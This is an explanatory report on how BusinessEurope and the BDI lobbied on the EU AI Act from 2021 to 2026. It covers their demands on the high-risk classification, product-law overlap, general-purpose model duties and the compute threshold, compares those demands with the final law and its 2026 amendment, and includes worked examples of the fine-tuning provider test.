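# BusinessEurope and the Federation of German Industries (BDI): lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

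## The two federations, their leaders and the law they lobby on

The business federations BusinessEurope and the Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) have lobbied on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems and models according to the risk they pose. Both have accepted that Europe should have such a law, but they have pressed the EU to apply the Act's strictest rules to fewer systems, to impose fewer demands on companies that build general-purpose models and, from 2025, to postpone parts of the Act. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

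### Who belongs to the federations

BusinessEurope's direct members are the national business federations of 36 European countries, according to the self-description published with its *Joint industry statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2023). That is nine more countries than the EU has. Large companies can join through a separate Advisory and Support Group. BusinessEurope is also a recognised "European social partner", which means that the Commission must consult it, along with the trade unions, before proposing laws on employment and social policy. This right was of little use on the AI Act, which the EU passed mainly as single-market law, so BusinessEurope has had to lobby on it like everyone else.

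The BDI has around forty members, each an association for a branch of German industry. Several are represented among the vice presidents for 2025 and 2026 listed on the BDI's *Presidential Board* page, including the mechanical engineering association VDMA (Bertram Kawlath), the car industry association VDA (Hildegard Müller), the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI (Gunther Kegel) and the digital association Bitkom (Ralf Wintergerst). The heads of Siemens, SAP, Bosch and Deutsche Telekom sit on the wider board. Most of these companies build AI into machines, vehicles and business software, or use it in their own plants. They do not train the largest models, which helps explain why the BDI often speaks of "industrial AI".

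Two German federations belong to BusinessEurope: the BDI, which handles economic and industrial policy, and the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA), which handles labour and social policy. The machinery association VDMA, the BDI and BusinessEurope may therefore all lobby in Brussels for the same German machine-tool maker. When the BDI and BusinessEurope ask for the same thing, their positions are not independent, because the BDI is a member of BusinessEurope.

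### The leaders and what they have said

A full-time director general runs BusinessEurope's Brussels secretariat, under a president whom the members elect. The BDI's president is an industrialist who serves two-year terms alongside a business career, and a salaried director general runs the Berlin headquarters.

Markus J. Beyrer, an Austrian who had earlier run Austria's industry federation, became director general of BusinessEurope in December 2012. He held the post throughout the negotiation of the Act and spoke for the federation again in November 2025, when the Commission proposed to amend it. His fullest early comment on the law dates from 11 December 2023, three days after negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on the text. "We need a rulebook on AI," he said in the press release from BusinessEurope (2023), and he called the deal a positive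 step. But he argued that negotiators had rushed a very complex law and left so many questions open that companies might hold back investment in Europe. He hoped guidelines and secondary legislation would settle those questions.

Siegfried Russwurm was president of the BDI from 2021 to 2024, nearly the whole time the Act was being made. He sat on the managing board of Siemens from 2008 to 2017 and chairs the supervisory boards of thyssenkrupp and Voith, according to acatech, the German academy of engineering, which in April 2026 announced him as its next president. Any comment he made on the December 2023 deal drew little notice, so the BDI's view of the Act in his years has to come from its papers. In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (September 2023), the BDI welcomed the EU's risk-based approach, then compared the drafts of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council (the body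 of member states' governments) and said which it preferred on each point.

In that September 2023 paper, the BDI assumed that only points already raised by one of the three institutions could still enter the law, so it left out other changes it would have liked. Leaving a point out is therefore no sign that the BDI was content with it.

Peter Leibinger succeeded Russwurm at the start of 2025, after the BDI's general assembly elected him in November 2024. He is a mechanical engineer and a shareholder in Trumpf, his family's machine-tool and laser company, where he was chief technology officer until 2023 and has since chaired the supervisory board. As of December 2026, members have re-elected him for a second two-year term, which the BDI says will start on 1 January 2027. Russwurm remains a vice president, a post the federation's rules give to the president's immediate predecessor.

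Leibinger talks about AI chiefly as a question of industrial survival. "Industrial AI can become our new growth story," he said in a podcast of the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in June 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *BDI-Präsident*, a news agency report of 20 June, he said that German industrial production had fallen by 14 percent since 2018 and that he saw no sign of the decline slowing. He said AI in factories could keep production in the country, because Germany still makes high-technology goods in close contact with customers and suppliers, a strength that rivals would find hard to copy.

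He said a robot or AI tax would be a logical consequence if AI and robots replaced well-paid industrial jobs, because contributions from those jobs fund German social insurance. But he thought a tax levied only in Germany could hurt the country in international competition. He also expected AI to become a considerable cost for industrial users. When asked, he agreed that it was a problem that the large language models come from the United States and China. He saw the US government's move to stop the AI company Anthropic from exporting its newest model as the first sign that AI could be used as a geostrategic weapon.

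The agency report contains nothing from Leibinger on the AI Act, though it condenses a longer conversation in which he may have discussed it. On regulation in general, he has suggested that politicians could signal a change of direction by suspending some rules for a while. Rhein-Zeitung's *Industrie drängt auf Tempo bei Reformen* (2026), an agency story of 24 November, links the growing use of AI in industry with a call for faster reforms, which it attributes to the BDI as a body. Other people in the federation have made the detailed demands on the Act during Leibinger's presidency.

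### How a position is made and delivered

The BDI's member associations hold the formal authority in the federation. Their chairs, together with the president and vice presidents, form the Executive Board, which adopts the guidelines for the federation's work, can set up committees and decides who sits on them, according to the BDI's *Board of Directors* page. The Presidential Board directs the content of the work. Below the two boards are the committees and working groups, in which more than 1,000 people from companies take part, according to *BDI*, a profile on the trade-fair portal messe.tv. A position on, say, medical devices with AI in them thus reaches the BDI from firms and sector associations that know the product, and from the firms that would bear the cost of the rule.

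Policy staff then write and sign the paper. Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026), of the BDI's department for digitalisation and innovation, signed the federation's paper of 23 February 2026 on the Digital Omnibus on AI. They called the amendment an important opportunity to stabilise how the Act takes effect, but warned that without changes it could make the rules more complicated. Five weeks later the BDI filed the subject in the German parliament's lobby register. The description in that entry, *Weiterentwicklung des Rechtsrahmens im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz (AI Act)* (BDI, 2026), is close to a German translation of the paper's summary. The federal government has a vote in the Council, and persuading it is one of the more direct ways for a German federation to change EU legislation.

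The BDI often has a senior official below the president speak to the press. In May 2026, for example, its deputy director general, Holger Lösch, urged the EU institutions in a BDI statement to agree on relief for industrial AI. BusinessEurope usually speaks through Beyrer. It also works with other trade associations, as it did on the joint industry statement of February 2023.

The BDI also lobbies through consultations on draft laws. In October 2025 the BDI (2025) commented on the German bill that was to name the authorities enforcing the Act, and asked for it to pass quickly. The federation's register entry of that December, *Zügige Umsetzung des Durchführungsgesetzes der KI-Verordnung vorantreiben* (2025), sets out the arrangement it wanted: the Federal Network Agency as the central authority, existing regulators keeping their own sectors, a coordination centre, and test environments in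 which companies can try out AI under supervision. In the same year the BDI was asking Brussels for more time. It could consistently make both requests, because a company that wants to know what a law requires needs an authority to ask, whenever the duties begin.

BusinessEurope and the BDI are both in the EU Transparency Register, under numbers 3978240953-79 and 1771817758-48 respectively. The BDI is also in the German lobbying register, under R000534. Organisations use these registers to declare their yearly spending on lobbying, in bands, and how many people lobby for them. The Commission separately publishes the meetings its commissioners and senior officials hold with lobbyists.

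Spending totals and meeting counts are a poor measure of the campaign on the AI Act. A federation's spending total covers every subject on which it lobbies, which for the BDI include corporate tax, public procurement, China, raw materials and defence. It leaves out what member associations and companies spend under their own names. Adding the BDI's total to BusinessEurope's could count the same money twice, because the BDI's subscription helps to fund BusinessEurope. Until 2025 the Commission did not have to publish meetings held by officials below director-general, so the records for the years in which officials drafted and negotiated the Act miss most contacts with the people who worked on the text. A recorded meeting is evidence of access, but only a comparison of demands with the final law can begin to show whether the meeting changed a clause. The German register is more helpful for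 that comparison, because lobbyists have to name the laws they want to influence and file their main papers.

### The law

Negotiations on the final text of the Act began in June 2023. According to Ashkar and Schröder's *Das Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz der Europäischen Union (KI-Verordnung)*, the European election due a year later put the negotiators under heavy pressure to finish, and the outcome stayed in doubt until the end. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

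The AI Act bans a few uses outright, including social scoring and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. Fines for breaking the bans can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, published after the December 2023 deal.

Most of the Act's weight falls on high-risk AI systems. Companies may sell these only if they meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. A system can become high-risk in two ways:

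- **Through a product (Annex I).** This annex lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and if that law also demands that an outside body check the product before sale. Such a check, whether by an outside body or by the maker, is a conformity assessment. The Act applies directly to products in Section A of the annex, such as machinery, radio equipment and medical devices. It reaches those in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only through their own sector laws.
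- **Through a use (Annex III).** This annex lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. A system on the list can still escape the high-risk label if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

Software that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III. A camera system trained to stop a press when a hand comes too close may fall under Annex I, the route that troubles manufacturers most. ZVEI (2025) singled out the poor fit between this route and existing product law as an especially serious defect of the Act.

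The law places the heaviest duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and lighter ones on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A provider can show compliance by following harmonised standards, technical norms that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but a system that meets one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Without finished standards, a manufacturer has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy means for its product.

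Separate rules, absent from the 2021 proposal, apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models. The European Commission noted in its statement on the December 2023 deal that these models came to prominence while the bill was under negotiation. All providers of GPAI models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also document their models and give information to companies that build on them, unless a model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. If training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

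The legislators staggered the start of these duties over three years from entry into force:

| Original date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I; GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

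## Narrowing which AI systems count as high-risk

To keep more AI out of the high-risk category, BusinessEurope and the BDI have asked for a narrower definition of AI and a shorter Annex III. Their most persistent demand, which concerns Annex I, is that product law govern AI inside products.

### The definition of AI and the drafts of 2021 to 2023

Six months after the Commission's proposal, BusinessEurope's position paper *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (27 October 2021) welcomed the risk-based approach but called the definition of AI too broad. The Commission had defined AI as software built with any of several listed techniques, including statistical methods, so an ordinary sales forecast could have counted. BusinessEurope preferred the definition of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had advised the Commission. That definition focuses on systems that display intelligent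 behaviour and act with some autonomy.

BusinessEurope went further in the same paper, asking for high-risk rules only "where a clear regulatory gap has been demonstrated". The EU would have had to show, area by area, that existing law missed some danger from AI before it added anything. Makers of lifts or medical devices, who already work under detailed safety law, would have faced no high-risk rules unless the EU showed such a gap. The legislators did not adopt this test, and Annex I extended the high-risk rules to AI covered by a list of product laws.

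While the Council was preparing its own draft, BusinessEurope praised the draft for tying the definition to autonomy and for avoiding a blanket high-risk label. But it complained that the high-risk category overlapped with product safety law and that Annex III gave no clear method for deciding what was high-risk.

In its September 2023 comparison of the three drafts, the BDI preferred the Council's and the Parliament's definitions of AI to the Commission's because both followed the OECD's, which companies also encounter outside Europe. It wanted the law to cover only machine-based systems "with learning capability" that work with elements of autonomy. The BDI thought the Parliament's wording covered any program that produces an output unless it was read together with a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law. Recitals are not binding on their own, so the BDI wanted those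 limits in the definition itself.

Under the final Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but need not. In its paper of 23 February 2026 on the Digital Omnibus, the BDI (2026) asked the EU to make adaptivity an essential characteristic of an AI system. A manufacturer often trains a camera model, freezes it and ships exactly what it tested. If adaptivity means learning after sale, such a model would fall outside the Act, however dangerous its failures. But the BDI also counted a change of "behaviour" in response to new input data as adaptivity, and almost any program changes its behaviour in this way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the definition.

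In its 2023 paper, the BDI proposed that AI in a product should count as high-risk only if it directly influences the safety features that make an outside check of the product necessary. For example, a press may need such a check because it can crush a hand. AI that stops the press would then be high-risk, but AI that plans its maintenance would not.

For Annex III, the BDI welcomed the Council's exemption for systems that play a purely accessory part in a decision. It opposed the Parliament's plan to make providers notify a regulator and wait for confirmation that they had not misclassified a system. The final law has an exemption and no waiting period, but a provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment and register the system. The BDI welcomed the Commission's later proposal to drop the registration, but the legislators kept it in 2026 and only shortened the form.

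The Parliament also wanted companies that deploy high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, examining how the AI could affect people's rights. The BDI marked its preferred draft of this requirement as "none". It called the requirement an unjustified barrier to market entry, and said it was superfluous because the Parliament's draft already made fundamental rights part of the provider's risk management. Elsewhere in the paper, the BDI also criticised that risk-management rule as too broad and undefined to evaluate, so neither check would have remained if legislators had acted on both complaints.

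### Exclusion or Section B

By July 2025 the Act was in force and the Commission was preparing to simplify it. The summary of the BDI's *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* (2025) asked for Annex I products to be excluded from the Act. The detailed proposal instead called for merging Sections A and B of the annex and treating all products in it as Section B products already were.

A lift with AI-controlled doors shows the difference. Lifts are in Section A, so the AI's provider must meet the Act's requirements directly once they start to apply. If the EU excluded Annex I, only lift law would apply, and the AI would face no AI-specific requirements unless that law were amended. If the EU moved lifts to Section B, the AI could still be high-risk, but the requirements would apply only after the EU had written them into lift law.

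The BDI added the condition that the EU declare the Act a "maximum harmonisation" law. This would have made Section B milder, because sector rules could have matched the Act's requirements but not exceeded them.

The paper's practical reasons are that standards for AI were late, manufacturers could not tell how they would fit with existing standards, and the bodies that check products were already short of capacity. It also argues that Annex I products pose some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights of any AI under the Act, yet carry some of the heaviest duties. That argument omits the main reason for regulating these products, which is to prevent physical injuries, such as the loss of a finger in a badly designed press.

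Cars have been in Section B from the start, but the BDI objected even to the transfer that Section B provides for, in which the Act's requirements are written into vehicle approval law. It warned that this would duplicate audits and documents and make EU rules diverge from the United Nations vehicle regulations. For the car industry, at least, outright exclusion looks closer to what the BDI wanted.

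In February 2026 the BDI asked only for the merger. On 10 March, *Digital Fitness Check* (Dose, Halada, Heckler et al., 2026) repeated the request on the federation's behalf. It also opposed any new labour law on AI, arguing that existing laws, including the AI Act, already protect workers' rights and safety.

### Research, corporate groups and the impact assessment

The BDI also wanted broader exemptions for research and development, whatever the product. The Act already exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, along with most development work before a sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. The BDI wanted to extend the exemption to such tests and to AI placed on the market solely for research and development.

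The legislators instead let makers of Section A products test high-risk AI in the real world under a testing plan, as providers of Annex III systems already could. Member states may allow similar tests for Section B products if the company agrees on a plan with an authority.

In its July 2025 paper, the BDI also proposed a "corporate privilege" under which the Act would not apply when one company in a group supplies AI to another. It reasoned that the Act mostly guards against risks in public and consumer services, and that these risks seldom arise inside a company. It made an exception wherever protecting employees is a valid aim of the rule, for instance in recruitment. If read broadly, the exception would remove much of the privilege, since the people in-house AI can harm are mostly employees. By February 2026 the BDI had narrowed its request to confirmation that a company does not become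 the provider of an AI model merely by sharing it within its group. The 2026 amendment includes neither proposal.

The fundamental rights impact assessment had meanwhile become Article 27 of the Act, and the BDI asked the EU to delete it. It now mainly argued that the assessment covers practically the same concerns as the data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 27 applies to deployers, although the BDI's paper describes it as a duty of providers. It covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so a typical machine builder does not have to carry out the assessment.

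The two assessments overlap where a system handles personal data. The legislators kept the duty but let a deployer refer to its data protection assessment or paste in the relevant parts, and they told the Commission's AI Office to develop a template.

Annex III also remained unchanged. The BDI had wanted to remove some applications and to exclude organisational software in health care, such as programs that manage hospital beds, because it saw no material risk to fundamental rights there. That is plausible for a program that counts free beds, but much less so for one that decides which patient gets the last intensive care bed.

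### A connected hob under the Radio Equipment Directive

BusinessEurope's dispute with the Commission over the Radio Equipment Directive concerns Article 6(1) of the AI Act, the rule that makes AI in products high-risk. The directive is a Section A law for products that communicate by radio, which now include many household appliances. An example would be an electric hob with Wi-Fi whose AI monitors the pans through a camera and cuts the heat before a fire starts.

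1. The Wi-Fi makes the hob radio equipment, so a law in Annex I covers it.
2. The AI is there to prevent a fire, which makes it a safety component.
3. Article 6(1) adds one more condition: the product law must require an outside body to check the hob before sale.
4. Under the directive, the need for that check can depend on standards. A maker that fully applies the harmonised standards for the use of radio spectrum may assess the hob itself. A maker that does not must go to an outside body.

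BusinessEurope's *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025) concludes that the AI in a hob that complies with standards is not high-risk, because the hob does not need a third-party assessment. The wording of Article 6(1) gives this reading some support, because a manufacturer that may assess its own product is hardly "required" to have a third party do it. According to BusinessEurope, the Commission holds that the AI is high-risk regardless of whether standards exist or the manufacturer applied them. BusinessEurope wanted the Commission to change this view before it became a precedent for other products.

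BusinessEurope's paper does not give the Commission's reasons, but one is obvious. If following a standard changed how a product was classified, two identical hobs could be treated differently because only one maker had used a radio standard, even though that standard has nothing to do with whether the AI detects a burning pan.

The BDI agreed with BusinessEurope in a footnote to its own July 2025 paper. The BDI complained that, in discussions of the directive, some people treated outside checks as mandatory where the law allows internal ones, and wrongly classed AI for cybersecurity as a safety component.

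The 2026 amendment settles the general question largely in line with the Commission's position. According to a recital, AI can be high-risk even if the manufacturer may choose self-assessment based on standards. A manufacturer that chooses self-assessment must also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Following standards can save the cost of an outside assessment body, but the duties for high-risk systems still apply.

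However, the legislators added a separate exception for radio products. A product no longer meets the condition in Article 6(1) if it needs an outside check solely because of risks other than health and safety, and the new paragraph names radio spectrum and interference as examples. Under this wording, the hob's AI is not high-risk, even though its failure could burn down a kitchen, because the outside check concerns only the radio. The exception comes close to the link the BDI proposed in 2023 between the AI and the reason for the check, and it gives BusinessEurope most of what it wanted for radio equipment.

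### Does the Act regulate products twice?

Manufacturers already have to assess risks, keep technical files and, for some dangerous products, pay an outside body to check them. The federations call the AI Act's second set of duties double regulation. The BDI says that, for cars, approval law and the United Nations rules already cover all relevant aspects of high-risk AI, particularly in automated driving and driver assistance.

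Industry groups also point to cost. In a statement of 12 March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), the European digital industry association, cited a Commission analysis that puts compliance costs for a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system at up to €319,000 initially and €150,000 a year after that. It also cited other studies that put the initial cost at €600,000. These are large sums for a small firm, but they cover all compliance work. The double-regulation argument depends on how much of that work product law already requires, which the figures do not show.

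The Act already combined some of the procedures. For a Section A product, the check on the AI is part of the product's ordinary conformity assessment, and a company can cover AI risks in its existing risk and quality management. The legislators wrote in the recitals to the 2026 amendment that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, because it deals with faults specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour. They later conceded in the same recitals that the Act and machinery law "might lead to overlaps".

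Trade unions argue that product law leaves a gap. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the invented example of a forklift truck with an AI that should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise a person, and the driver has to brake. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault, because there is no record. An inspector can test whether a brake has enough force, but whether a model will recognise a crouching person in poor light depends on the data it learned from. Ståhl and Romani say that machinery law has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on data governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality management.

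They somewhat overstate the overlap, since the procedures do overlap but the substantive requirements do so only in part. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires protection against corruption of safety software. It also has a few rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including a requirement that their safety software record data on its safety-related decisions. That requirement could cover the missing record in the forklift story if a model frozen before sale counts as self-evolving, which is debatable. But the regulation has nothing comparable to the AI Act's rules on training data. The legislators evidently saw a gap as well, since they ordered the Commission to add AI requirements to machinery law.

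### What changed for machinery in 2026

The BDI and the unions describe the result of the political deal of 7 May 2026 differently. The BDI writes in its article *AI Act Omnibus* that AI under the Machinery Regulation "will no longer be automatically classified as high-risk". Ståhl and Romani write that the legislators deleted the reference to the Machinery Regulation, so the Act's obligations no longer apply to AI safety components in machines.

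Neither account quite matches the adopted law. The European Union moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Article 6(1) still applies to Section B products, so the forklift's AI brake remains high-risk if it meets the usual conditions. However, the requirements that normally apply to high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law that it adopts itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. These requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including its rules on data, human oversight, logs and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

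The Act's own requirements for the remaining Annex I products start on that same day, so if the Commission acts on time, the forklift's AI will go without them no longer than the AI in a lift. The unions' worry is better founded if the Commission is late or selective. The requirements begin automatically for a lift, but for a forklift they begin only once the Commission has acted and neither legislator has objected. The word "relevant" also leaves room for argument about what to carry over. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, but, as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law.

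The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control no longer counts if its failure would not endanger anyone. Ståhl and Romani fear that further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. The present wording covers it, both because its purpose is to prevent injury and because its failure could cause injury.

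The amendment moved only the machinery law from Section A to Section B, so the BDI's demand to merge the two sections failed. The Parliament's draft, however, would have moved all of Section A into Section B, and a joint industry statement published by BSA, a software industry association, supported this. The Commission had proposed the move for medical devices, as DIGITALEUROPE (2026) noted in February, but medical devices, radio equipment, toys and lifts all remain in Section A. The legislators also did not adopt the BDI's proposed general rule that sector law must never go beyond the Act.

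In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is too harsh for machinery, where the legal route has changed completely, but it may prove right for the products left in Section A. The amendment offers those products relief case by case. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit a requirement of the Act because product law protects people at least as well. BusinessEurope had wanted the EU to prove a gap in product law before regulating, as it argued in 2021, but the Act's requirements now apply unless the Commission finds no gap.

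## Duties for general-purpose AI models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. A large language model has no single purpose, since one company can use it to draft emails and another to screen job applicants. To cover such models, the Parliament proposed Article 28b in June 2023, a set of duties for the makers of "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

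### The dispute over Article 28b

The BDI agreed in September 2023 that the law needed a strategy for general-purpose AI models, but it rejected the Parliament's. The BDI wanted a provider's duties to fall on whoever decides what an AI system is for. The maker of a language model may never learn that a customer has built a recruitment tool on it, in which case the maker cannot reduce the tool's risks.

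For this reason, the BDI opposed the duty to assess a model's risks. It asked legislators to limit the duty to known, concrete risks, but two sentences later asked them to delete it. It also opposed safeguards against illegal output, because a text's legality often depends on context. It thought governments, not companies, should define and evaluate risks to democracy. That objection has some merit, since software companies have no accepted way to measure their products' effect on the rule of law.

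The Parliament wanted makers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The BDI called this technically unfeasible, very burdensome or already regulated, pointing out that EU copyright law has let rights holders opt out of text and data mining since 2019. The BDI's case was weaker here, because an author who has opted out still needs some way to find out whether a company ignored the opt-out.

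The BDI accepted that model makers should have limited duties to inform companies further down the supply chain, for instance about how a model's output can be explained. It did not want model makers to monopolise information that other companies need to meet their own duties for high-risk AI systems. It also wanted large companies, as well as small ones, to be protected against unfair contract terms imposed by a stronger party. On these points, the BDI was representing its members as customers of the model makers.

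Its main argument holds for risks that depend on use, but some risks arise in the model itself. A model that can give working instructions for culturing a dangerous pathogen has this ability before anyone builds a product on it, and may carry it into every product. A machine builder that rents the model over the internet sees only its answers. The maker has the training data and the weights, the numbers set by training, so it can test the model without its safeguards, retrain it or withhold it. Outsiders can test a model thoroughly if the maker publishes the weights, but by then nobody can recall it. The Act reflects this concern by defining systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can be "propagated at scale across the value chain".

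The adopted law gave the BDI part of what it wanted:

| Subject | BDI's request in 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment by the model's maker | Delete it or limit it to known risks | Required only for models with systemic risk |
| Effects on democracy, the rule of law and the environment | Delete the duty or make it precise | No separate duty, but systemic risk can include harm to "society as a whole" |
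| Safeguards against illegal output | Leave them to whoever knows the use | No general duty for model providers |
| Summary of training data | Delete it | Required of all GPAI providers |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Limited duties | Required, with an exemption for some open-source models |

The Act goes further on training data than the text the BDI had opposed, because the summary that providers must publish covers all training content, copyrighted or not. It is much closer to the BDI's position on risk assessment, since most GPAI providers do not have to assess systemic risks. That duty depends largely on whether a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

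### The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it uses the threshold as a proxy for those capabilities. Training a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would pass the threshold after about 29 days.

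In July 2025, in *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the BDI called the thresholds in Article 51(2) "arbitrary". It described them as based on computing power, the number of users or the scale of deployment, but Article 51(2) contains only a computing threshold. User numbers appear in Annex XIII, which lists criteria for a separate procedure. Under that procedure, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. The other criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, level of autonomy and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But no number of users triggers the systemic-risk duties without a decision by the Commission.

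The BDI also complained that there were no clear criteria for a model's actual risk. This is a better point, because the criteria in Annex XIII mostly cover what a model can do and how widely people use it, not how likely it is to cause harm.

The threshold is a crude measure of capability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. Yet on many tests it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

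The counting rules leave further gaps. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The Commission does not require the developer to count the computation that went into the larger model, although much of the small model's ability comes from it. Nor does it count research that leads to more efficient training methods. As these methods improve, more capable models can stay below a fixed threshold. Some models above the threshold will also fall far behind the best models as those advance.

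A threshold based on training compute has the advantage that developers can estimate the total before a large training run, because they have to reserve chips for it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent in the estimate. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training is complete.

The BDI wanted more flexible thresholds based on "actual risk not addressed in other regulation". However, determining a model's actual risk requires testing, which is one of the duties that the threshold triggers. Under the BDI's approach, a provider might therefore have to test a model to find out whether the duty to test applied.

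The rules already allow some flexibility. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not match the most advanced models. The Commission makes that comparison as of the time of notification, not against a fixed level. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot avoid the systemic-risk label by pointing to its own safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act.

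The threshold is defensible as a trigger for notifying a regulator, but it is a poor measure of danger. How well the rule works for efficient models depends on whether the Commission uses its power to designate models below the threshold. The BDI repeated its complaint in February 2026, noting that the proposed Digital Omnibus had left the threshold unchanged.

### When a company that adapts a model becomes its provider

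Few of the BDI's members are likely to train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but far more will fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. A pump manufacturer might fine-tune a model on repair reports so that it can advise technicians. If this made the manufacturer the provider of a GPAI model, it would take on a provider's duties. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* said that many EU businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that small modifications should not bring undue burdens.

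In 2023 the BDI argued that whoever sets an AI system's purpose should be responsible for it. That would often be a company like a pump manufacturer that builds a repair assistant on another developer's model. By July 2025 the BDI was warning against an "inappropriate shifting of responsibilities" from model providers to fine-tuners and users. The two positions are compatible if the manufacturer is responsible for the assistant and the developer for the underlying model. But the BDI's emphasis had moved from protecting model makers to protecting their customers.

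The BDI largely welcomed the Commission's draft guidelines on this question. Under the draft's main test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The final version, published three days after the BDI's paper, kept this test, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. It also clarified that the test applies only to downstream companies, not to a developer that continues to train its own model.

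Suppose the pump manufacturer downloads a model with 30 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. The same estimate as before gives the original training computation:

6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

A third of this is 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Three cases show how the rule works:

1. The manufacturer trains the model on 500 million tokens of repair reports. This takes 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, one part in 20,000 of the original training, so the manufacturer does not become a provider.
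2. A group of companies trains the same model on 4 trillion more tokens. This takes 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so whoever places the result on the market becomes a provider. Its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification.
3. A company trains the model on 200 billion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. This is far below 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. But if the company does not know how much computation the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The company is then over the limit.

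The third company would become a provider only because it did not know how much computing power was used to train the original model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, model makers must include the computing resources they used in the documentation they prepare for authorities. The list of what they must give companies building on the model includes the number of parameters but not the computing resources, and a company also needs the number of training tokens to estimate them. For the BDI's members, a duty to pass on the total computing power used would be a modest and useful improvement.

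If the original model poses systemic risk, a company that exceeds the one-third threshold must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. If the company cannot find out how much computation was used to train the original, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

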